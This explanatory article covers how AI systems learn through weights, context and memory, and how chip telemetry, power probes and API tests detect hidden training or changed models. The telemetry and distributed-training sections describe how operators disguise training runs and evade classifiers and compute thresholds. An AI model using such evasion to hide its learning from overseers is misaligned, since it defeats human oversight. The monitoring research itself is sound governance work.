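# The footprint of AI learning through weight updates, context and external memory

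## Three ways a model can gain a skill, and who can see each

Machine learning usually means changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, can also get better at a task without any change to the weights. The model can draw on instructions or examples in the text it is processing, or the software around it can keep notes from earlier work and supply them again later. These three routes differ greatly in how much computing power they use and what traces they leave, so a data-centre operator may easily detect one new skill while only a single customer knows about another.

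This matters for safety because most testing of AI systems happens before release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators measure a system once, as if it were finished, and so miss whatever it learns afterwards.

### One skill by three routes

Suppose a freight company has its own command-line program for booking containers. No language model has been trained on it, so a model that has to use it will get many of the commands wrong.

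The company could train the model. Its engineers would collect a few thousand correct bookings, run the model on them, measure how far each output is from the right command, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right command more likely. In *Teaching AI to learn*, the news site Transformer describes weights as the strengths of connections between simple units. These strengths start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. After training, the skill is stored in the weights, so the model no longer needs the manual, and anyone who copies the weight file also gets the skill. The same weights also store the model's other abilities, and new training can overwrite those, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers normally fix the weights before release, so telling a deployed chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them.

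A cheaper option is to paste the program's manual into the model's context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. With the manual there, the model gets the commands right. This is in-context learning, and Transformer dates its first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Context windows have since grown much larger. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 25 novels. But the skill lasts only as long as the session, and in a new session without the manual, the model goes back to guessing the commands.

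External memory can carry what a model learns from one session to the next. Suppose the model runs as an agent, working through a task in steps and operating other software. It tries the booking program, finds that bookings fail unless the port code comes before the date, and writes this down in a file. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a setup in which Claude checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task and can create, edit or delete files there. Claude requests these operations, and the customer's own application carries them out on storage that the customer controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session begins with a fresh context window, and knowledge is carried over in instruction files that people write and in notes that Claude writes from their corrections.

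A note in a file does nothing until the software puts it back into the context window, so external memory is in a sense in-context learning with notes that persist. That persistence seems to matter a lot in practice. In a review of the field, *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) judge that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes around the model: stored memory, reusable written procedures, and better-defined connections to tools. In their example, a coding agent has to add a feature to a large body of code, and project notes and written conventions make the job easier even if the underlying model stays the same.

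### Sorting the routes by what persists

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning. In-context learning accumulates over the turns of one session and disappears when the session ends. Storage-based learning uses an external store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions. Parameter-based learning changes the system's parameters, usually its weights, in response to what happens after deployment.

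Pacchiardi and colleagues also formalize the idea. After turn *t* of session *s*, the system has an internal state *z*, which may include earlier messages, stored memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). They call a system frozen if *z* never changes from its starting value, so that the same question has the same distribution of answers for any user on any day. Most people use the word more loosely, for a model whose weights stay fixed while it is in use. Such a model can still learn plenty from its context.

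*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, proposes clearing the context, removing the stored records or restoring the old weights to find out where an improvement persists. If the bookings start failing again after the freight company deletes the agent's notes and opens a new session, the skill was in the notes.

One system can use all the levels together, and a few designs, such as those that train a cache or update some weights during use, fit none of them neatly. A store or a weight update can serve a single user or everyone, and when it is shared, one customer's experience changes what another customer gets. Pacchiardi and colleagues restrict their parameter level to systems that keep adapting by themselves, which leaves out one-off fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) and new releases from the developer. That restriction makes sense for their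 purpose but matters little for the question of what learning leaves behind, since fine-tuning and full training both change weights and produce a file.

A system that thinks for longer, for example by sampling fifty answers and picking the best, may well give a better answer, but it is usually unchanged once the query is over. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses persistence to separate learning after deployment from this kind of one-off computation. In-context learning is a borderline case by that test because it persists only for a session.

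### Counting the compute

AI computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. To produce output, a model runs a forward pass, in which the input goes through the network layer by layer. Each weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights in use needs about 2N FLOP per token.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, explains that this is because the computer has to calculate gradients (how much the error would shift with a small change in a number) for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. The forward pass takes about 2N operations per token and the backward pass about 4N, so training on T tokens takes about 6NT. *Scaling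 Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out this estimate, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, used the same multipliers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the estimate, with N as the number of active parameters, which matters because some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token.

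In an invented but realistic example, the freight company's model has 10 billion active parameters and the manual is 20,000 tokens long. Reading the manual once takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁴, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of worked bookings takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 1,500 times as much. But the fine-tuning happens once, while the model reads the manual in every session, so the totals are equal after 1,500 sessions. It takes more sessions to reach that point if a key-value cache stores the intermediate results for the manual, because the model need not process the text again. Notes in external memory take the same 2N FLOP per token whenever the model reads them back, plus the compute for the exploring that produced them.

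The 2N estimate omits the second term in Kaplan and colleagues' full count for a forward pass, which is 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values the model carries for each token. They dropped this term because their contexts were only about a thousand tokens long. In a standard design, the ratio of this term to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the width. For a width of 5,000, plausible for a 10-billion-parameter model, the term adds a third to the computation needed to read the 20,000-token manual and doubles the computation at 60,000 tokens. For very long prompts, 2N is a serious underestimate unless the model can handle them with less computation.

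In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones, which uses both kinds of pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, or rollout, another to score it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6N for the update, for a total of about 10N per token of rollout.

### What learning leaves, and who holds it

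The footprint of a way of learning is everything it leaves for someone to observe. It has four parts:

- compute and energy: the chip-hours and electricity that the learning uses;
- artifacts: stored objects that carry the skill, such as a weight file or a folder of notes;
- activity records: logs of prompts, outputs, tool calls and training jobs;
- changed behaviour: what the system can do now that it could not do before.

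Artifacts vary a lot in how much they reveal. Anyone at the freight company can open the agent's notes and read that the port code goes before the date. A fine-tuned weight file is far larger and harder to overlook, but nobody can work out the booking procedure by looking at its numbers. In-context learning doesn't have to produce a new artifact, because the manual already existed.

Four kinds of observer can notice some of this. The developer, the company that built the model, has the most complete view of its own training, but its view of customers' sessions depends on what it chooses to keep. By default OpenAI holds logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, though it can exempt approved customers. From June 2026 Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for at least 30 days, and customers could not opt out. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention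 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that it needs the data to catch sophisticated attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some risks show only across interactions, but proposes automated checks that give its staff a category and severity but no customer content. Within weeks Anthropic was also retreating, and Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that business customers had pushed back. Whether the developer of a leading model has any record of what the model learned in a session is therefore a commercial decision that can change within months.

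The cloud host owns the machines, and may be the same company as the developer or a close partner. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers, reports that hosts already collect customers' identities, the hardware they rent and for how long, power consumption, and network traffic between machines. Rental hours are very hard for a customer to falsify. Cloud services are normally designed so that the host can't access customers' code, data or training settings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that the amount of compute used can rule out some kinds of project, and that training and inference (running a model without updating it) have different computational signatures. A host could therefore probably recognise a very large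 training run. An inspector might one day also be able to detect weights changing in a chip's memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take less than three years to develop.

A regulator mostly knows what companies tell it, and Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission of models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The trade news site PPC Land reports that they have two weeks to do so once a model's cumulative training compute reaches, or is expected to reach, 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is about 17 million times the compute used for the freight company's fine-tune.

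Outside parties (independent researchers, rival firms, the eventual victim of an attack) can learn about a model's skills only from its behaviour and what companies publish. Behaviour helps only if they can use the system that learned the skill. A researcher who queries the same model from another account will not see a skill stored in one customer's notes.

If the freight company uses the model through the developer's online service, the position is roughly this:

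| Observer | Fine-tuned weights | Manual in the context window | Notes in external memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training job, data and new weights | Prompts and outputs, for as long as it keeps them | Notes as they pass through the context; the files stay with the customer |
| Cloud host | Chip-hours, power and network use of a small job | Ordinary inference | Ordinary inference, and perhaps some storage |
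| Regulator | Nothing, at this scale | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outside party | New behaviour, if the company gives others access | Only the bookings that reach them | Only the bookings that reach them |

In-context learning usually leaves a trace, but only the operator, whoever is running the system, holds it. The freight company, for example, still has the manual and very likely a log of every command. The content of a session vanishes completely only if neither the developer nor the customer keeps any of it, and even then the host's meters show that somebody ran a model. After an accident, the operator's records can establish what the system had learned and when, if the operator hands them over. They give advance warning only if the operator looks at them and speaks up.

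Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a more worrying case than a booking program, in which a coding system helps a security researcher and, as a side effect, becomes fluent in techniques for breaking into computers. The more visible that learning is, the longer others have to prepare by testing the system, restricting access to it or repairing the software it could attack. A frontier training run takes months on tens of thousands of chips, and many people know it is happening even if they cannot tell which skills it will produce. A skill that builds up in a folder of notes may go unnoticed until it is first used. Filters on the system's outputs can serve as a backstop, but Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to miss some new capabilities and to catch others "when it is already too late".

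## A training run seen through the power and activity of its chips

While a developer trains a leading model, the new weights exist only on the machines doing the training. Hosts normally can't read a customer's code, so a cloud host or inspector who wants to know whether training is going on has to look for other evidence. One source is the chips, which draw power, heat up and fill their memory in patterns that depend on the work they are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether those patterns are enough to tell training from all other work. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Such a halt would need a way to check that nobody is training.

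### Nine readings a second

AI developers mostly train on GPUs, chips first designed for graphics. NVIDIA's GPUs have built-in counters that measure their physical activity, and engineers call the readings telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the rest of the computer. Collecting them doesn't slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiler that other researchers used to distinguish kinds of inference made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. The readings contain no weights, data or code, so a host could collect them without breaking its promises to customers.

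The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, one of NVIDIA's large data-centre chips. The chips were training models in 867 runs and doing inference in 352. In the other 185, they were simulating physics, mining cryptocurrency, rendering video or sitting idle. The runs averaged about five GPU-minutes each. Rahman and Tajdari had disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

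Their software cut each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm. The classifier, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, first determines whether the chip is doing machine learning, then whether it is training. The second step leaves out the absolute levels of power and memory, which depend heavily on the model and chip, and relies on shape and rhythm. A single snapshot would be misleading because, in a separate test on one type of GPU, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does, and a language model reading a prompt came very close.

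The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and mistook 3.06% of the other windows for training (its false-positive rate). These figures come from 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so they must include disguised training, although the paper introduces them as results for undisguised work. But the classifier had usually seen other runs with the same disguise, which makes this an easier test than a real inspection.

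In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses and then retrained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. It recognised every disguise it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar ones, they held back each of 20 families of disguise in turn, and average detection was still 92.2%. Detection was 99.6 to 100% for disguised training on several GPUs at once, because the chips have to keep exchanging data, which produces a distinctive pattern. Small fine-tunes on a single chip were the hardest to recognise.

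In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. It may be closer to the normal case between rival governments, since neither would readily accept a detector it couldn't examine.

After training on eight GPU models, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. But the largest machine in the study held eight GPUs, while a leading developer's run uses tens of thousands of chips in many linked machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to stay distinctive because it needs so much communication. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation. They also tested only NVIDIA hardware, not the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

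### The energy cost of changing weights

A physical argument supports the statistics. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same tokens because it includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can't avoid this by disguising the run. The operator can spread the work out or do less of it, but the weights don't change without the backward pass.

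The comparison only holds for the same number of tokens. An outsider with a power meter doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens does as much arithmetic as one that trains. The energy argument would be most useful where operators have to declare their workload. Suppose a company reports that its 10-billion-parameter model processed a trillion tokens last month, all of it inference. That takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. If the chips used enough electricity for 6 × 10²² FLOP, the company would need to explain the difference.

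Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize as training from chip activity, because much of it consists of the model attempting tasks, which is inference. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI computing, notes that generating these attempts takes more chip time than the backward pass because memory speed limits generation. In the INTELLECT-2 project, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. A classifier that judges each chip separately could correctly label most of the chips in such a run as doing inference, so an inspector would have to find the minority that update weights.

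### False alarms among 10,000 chips

How reliable an alarm is depends on what share of the monitored chips are training. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and 100 of them are training. With a recall of 98.9%, the classifier flags about 99 of the 100. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the 402 alarms are real. If no chips were training, there would still be about 306 alarms.

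In the study, 97.4% of the alarms were real, but most of the runs were training runs. In a data centre that mainly serves chatbots, the share would be closer to the one in the invented example.

These rates are for short time windows, but an inspector could watch for much longer. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that runs only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day if every window carried the same risk. An inspector could easily filter out such scattered errors, for instance by ignoring any chip that doesn't look like training for a full hour. But some legitimate work may resemble training all the time, and watching for longer wouldn't correct those errors. The overall rates don't show which kind of error is more common. Accuracy hardly improves when the windows lengthen from 15 seconds to two minutes, which is weak evidence that some of the errors are persistent.

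The classifier outputs a probability, so its user can choose the threshold for raising an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want fewer, to avoid wrongly accusing its customers. Large training runs are also easier to detect than small ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady use near their peak and the pattern of communication between them as possible signs of frontier training. A hundred alarms that start together on neighbouring machines and last for weeks would stand out from three hundred scattered ones, but an alarm from a fine-tune on one chip would not.

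The readings are also easy to store. Nine numbers a second from each of 10,000 chips come to about 8 billion numbers a day, a small amount for a data centre, so a host could go back through old records if a suspicion arose later.

### Readings that the operator cannot forge

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. That's a fair assumption when a cloud host watches a customer, because the host controls the software that collects the readings. But a company that owns its chips could send a regulator invented numbers or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on hardware protection. The monitor has to read the counters by a route the operator can't tamper with, and the readings have to be signed with a key rooted in the hardware and protected against replays. Inspectors also have to be able to verify the monitoring software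 each time it starts, or the operator could swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Some of the parts already exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme from the company EQTY in which keys inside a computer's processor and GPU sign a record of the software and data loaded for training. This record can show how someone has used the hardware but can't prevent misuse. The scheme may be good enough within one country, where a major effort to defeat it would be hard to hide. It could also be used between countries until better hardware arrives, preferably backed by tamper-evident equipment and extra sensors.

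*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy. It derives signs of GPU activity from timing and memory behaviour, without the manufacturer's counters. These signs are statistical, and the paper offers them as a complement to other checks.

An inspector could also measure the chip's power use from outside. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale with a household smart plug on a desktop computer. For undisguised work, power at the socket rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported. Some of the disguised runs made the rest of the computer use more power, which the plug measured but the GPU's counters did not.

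Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, based a full study on outside measurement, the closest to a replication since June. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, another NVIDIA data-centre chip, and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier, of the same type as Rahman and Tajdari's, sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Small fine-tunes were again the hardest to classify.

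The clearest sign of training in these traces was the optimizer update, the step in which the chip writes the new weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, so the chip draws less power than during the heavy arithmetic before it. The probe was therefore detecting something very close to the weight change itself.

The replication has gaps. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and for inference they only had models read text repeatedly, without writing any. Rahman and Tajdari's snapshot test suggests that writing looks less like training than reading does, so leaving it out may have made inference harder to distinguish from training. A field trial would still have to cover both, because chatbots read and write.

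An outside probe also needs someone to install and guard it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The alternatives are worse for the operator. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Barnett, also at MIRI, considers what governments could do if they didn't trust chip monitoring. They could give each other full visibility into the work on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the income from inference.

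### Training split between providers

A developer might divide a training run among several accounts or cloud companies so that no single host sees all of it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. Their proposal relies largely on records that Heim and colleagues found hosts already keep. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that the companies will share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body. The last assumption is the weakest because it would require coordination between countries that currently have separate rules.

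Under this method, a host checks each job against thresholds for total compute, compute per second and the bandwidth between machines. The host classifies a job above all three as training and a job above only one or two as potential training. It then combines a customer's suspicious jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If their combined compute or compute per second is too high, an inspector reviews them.

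The limit on the rate matters because someone could otherwise stay below the limit on the total by stopping and starting. Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that a developer who complied would need three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the field would have advanced. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years averages about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At the chip speed given in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), that is roughly 1,100 H100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, running at full theoretical speed.

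Any large chatbot service is likely to exceed that, so the method would flag a lot of ordinary inference. Seferis and Fist argue that the false alarms are acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training and inspecting them is not too costly. Inspection becomes a bigger burden as companies devote more of their computing to inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* says this shift could also undermine rules based on training compute. Seferis and Fist ran no trial of their method, so there are no error rates to compare with those for telemetry.

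The paper identifies one case in which the method fails, where the separate parts of a run can train almost independently and exchange very little data. The experiments it cites cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters. The paper argues that at frontier scale even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be noticeable, particularly since a training run normally exchanges nothing with the outside world.

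*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the biggest developers have trained several frontier models by combining data centres, so traffic between sites is no longer suspicious in itself. Smaller groups have trained models of up to 40 billion parameters over the internet. Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models in late 2025, and that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips for it this decade.

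Rahman is less reassuring about a wealthy developer. His *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses simulations based on published experiments. He finds that distributed training could exceed every existing compute threshold on hardware too small to trigger monitoring, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The simulations extrapolate to sizes that nobody has tried. If they are right, telemetry would fail because nobody would be collecting it on those chips. MIRI wants governments to track chips from the start, register clusters by their memory as well as their speed, inspect suspicious sites and protect whistleblowers. A secret network would need technicians at tens of thousands of installations, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that all of them would keep quiet.

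### Learning that looks like inference

Even a perfect classifier would establish only that a chip is training. The nine readings don't identify the skill being learned, and they would probably be much the same for a model learning to book containers as for a model of the same size learning to break into computers. To find out what a run has taught the model, someone has to test it or inspect the training data.

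Learning without a weight update should not register as training. An agent that learns from a manual in its context window, or from notes it made last week, runs only forward passes, so the classifiers would presumably label its chips' activity as inference. This is a deduction from what the classifiers detect, and neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested such agents.

An agent reading a very long manual might occasionally set off a false alarm, because prompt reading closely resembled training in the snapshot test. An inspector who investigated would find the weights unchanged and would probably close the case without opening the agent's notes.

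## A small fine-tune and the changed weights it leaves behind

Small fine-tunes on a single chip were the hardest kind of training to recognise in both studies of chip activity. They are also common. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of just one such model, Llama-2 7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. A small job can finish so quickly that an observer is more likely to find the changed weights afterwards than to catch the training.

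### Two thin matrices

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the values passing through the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every grid. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it. Apart from a scaling constant, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the size of W, so the correction can change every number in W. But every row of that grid is a mixture of the 16 rows of A, which limits how complicated the correction can be. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported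 that the method cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory for training by a factor of three.

The trained matrices together form an adapter. An operator can store it as a separate file and load it alongside the original model, or permanently add the corrections to the original matrices, which produces a new weight file exactly as large as the old one.

An adapter can hold much less than a full set of weights, but a small fine-tune doesn't need much capacity. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did, provided that it was applied to all the layers. It fell behind once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

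In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to each attempt supplying only about one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters to store them in.

### Four minutes on one chip

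Suppose the freight company picks a model with 8 billion parameters and trains an adapter on 3 million tokens of worked bookings. Full fine-tuning would take the usual 6N FLOP per token, including 2N for the gradients of the weights. LoRA still needs the forward pass and the gradients of each layer's inputs, because the error has to pass back through the layers to reach all the adapter's matrices. But LoRA freezes the original weights, so it skips their gradients and calculates only those for A and B, which take much less compute. The total is about 4N FLOP per token.

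For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines counts 2d² + 6dr multiply-adds per token, compared with 3d² for full fine-tuning. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the 6dr term adds only 1.2% to 2d², so 4N is a good estimate.

The whole job then takes 4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶), or about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly 40% of an H100's theoretical speed, finishes it in four minutes. At a rental price of, say, $3 an hour, the chip time costs 20 cents. Preparing the data and trying different settings would probably take far longer than the training.

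Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, because it has to keep several extra numbers in memory for every weight. LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, so a company that can serve a model to customers already has nearly enough to fine-tune it this way.

This four-minute run is as long as eight of the 30-second windows in Rahman and Tajdari's study. An inspector who ignored every alarm shorter than an hour would also ignore this run.

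Going by Thinking Machines' parameter counts, a rank-16 adapter covering every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million parameters and takes up roughly 90 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store 2 bits per parameter, which would give this adapter a capacity of 88 million bits. Memorising the training text completely would take only about 3 million bits, at the usual rate of around one bit per token.

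### Has the model changed?

After the fine-tuning run, an observer can examine the model's files, answers, weights or activations (the intermediate values it calculates while processing text). These checks require very different access to the model.

| Check | What the observer needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The approved hashes and every file that the server loads | Whether any file differs |
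| Repeated API queries | An account, and readings from before the change | That the outputs have shifted |
| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights | The size and structure of the change, and sometimes its subject |
| Activation comparison | Both sets of weights and a machine to run them on | Often the subject of a narrow fine-tune |

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. An inspector who has recorded the hash of an approved weight file can hash the file again later to check whether it has changed. The inspector doesn't need to understand the weights or take a copy away.

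This check can miss an adapter. If the freight company keeps its adapter in a separate file, the original weight file still has its approved hash although the system now behaves differently, so the inspector has to check everything the server loads. Harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, also produce a new hash. And a matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the provider is using that file to serve customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for proving that a given output came from a given model. One took several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Another is much faster and uses a special kind of hash, but it only works if the provider cooperates.

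Most customers never see a model's weight file. They use the model through an API, an online connection that lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team wanted a test that any customer could afford to run every hour. Their test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens). These values vary between requests, partly because the server processes different customers' requests together. The test therefore averages each token's values over a batch of requests and measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier batch. It then shuffles the two batches together many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large.

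A test for changed weights scored 0.915 overall on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Asking the model a hundred algebra questions instead scored 0.878 and would cost $332.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. When they wrote to some of the providers, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases therefore remain unconfirmed, though the threshold for counting one was strict.

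Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. A follow-up by an overlapping team, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, gets by with the text alone. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters into the choice, and the odds between two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ are

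exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

When two answers have equal scores, the model is equally likely to give either one at any temperature (T). If a fine-tune raises one score by 0.05, the odds become only 1.05 to 1 at T = 1, but 148 to 1 at T = 0.01. At the lower temperature, a prompt that used to get each answer about half the time now nearly always gets the same one.

This test scored 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step and about 0.9 overall, and running it hourly costs $2.20 a year. The team checked 53 live services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

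Adapters were the hardest fine-tunes to detect in the 2025 study. In a small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. But the study probably made adapters seem harder to detect than they are, because it used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for both methods. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. The study's adapters also covered only some of the layers and were trained on at most 512 examples. If the freight company's 3 million tokens came as 3,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, its adapter would change the model a good deal more.

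But an outsider would have to be able to query the fine-tuned model. One server can hold many adapters in memory at once and apply a different one for each customer. A researcher who sends "x" to the public version every hour gets the unmodified model's answer, however many private adapters the server holds.

A provider could also change the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a service secretly does this by scoring how unlikely each answer would be from the model the provider claims to run. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that ran the claimed model. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The scoring requires the claimed model's own probabilities, so it suits open models best.

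None of these API tests can identify what the model has learned, and the tests for change can't even establish that it has learned anything. New server software or a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can also shift the output. In three incidents in 2025, rogue employees or a faulty update altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. A sensitive API test might have caught such a change, but it couldn't have distinguished an altered system prompt, which is in the context window, from a fine-tune, which is in the weights.

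### What did it learn?

Someone who holds both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. The result, ΔW, is another huge grid of numbers, but a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction v in the matrix's input and pushes the output along another direction, u, with strength σ. For a rank-16 adapter, the sum has at most 16 terms, however large the matrix is. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce matrices that look very different under this decomposition, so people may also be able to tell from the weights how a model was trained.

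Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions to detect unusual inputs. They take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model runs, they measure how closely its activations align with each direction, and flag any input whose measurement falls outside the range seen on earlier inputs. This produces many false alarms at first. For a model with 32 layers, and therefore 1,280 directions, they calculate that the false-alarm rate falls below about 1% after roughly 256,000 ordinary inputs.

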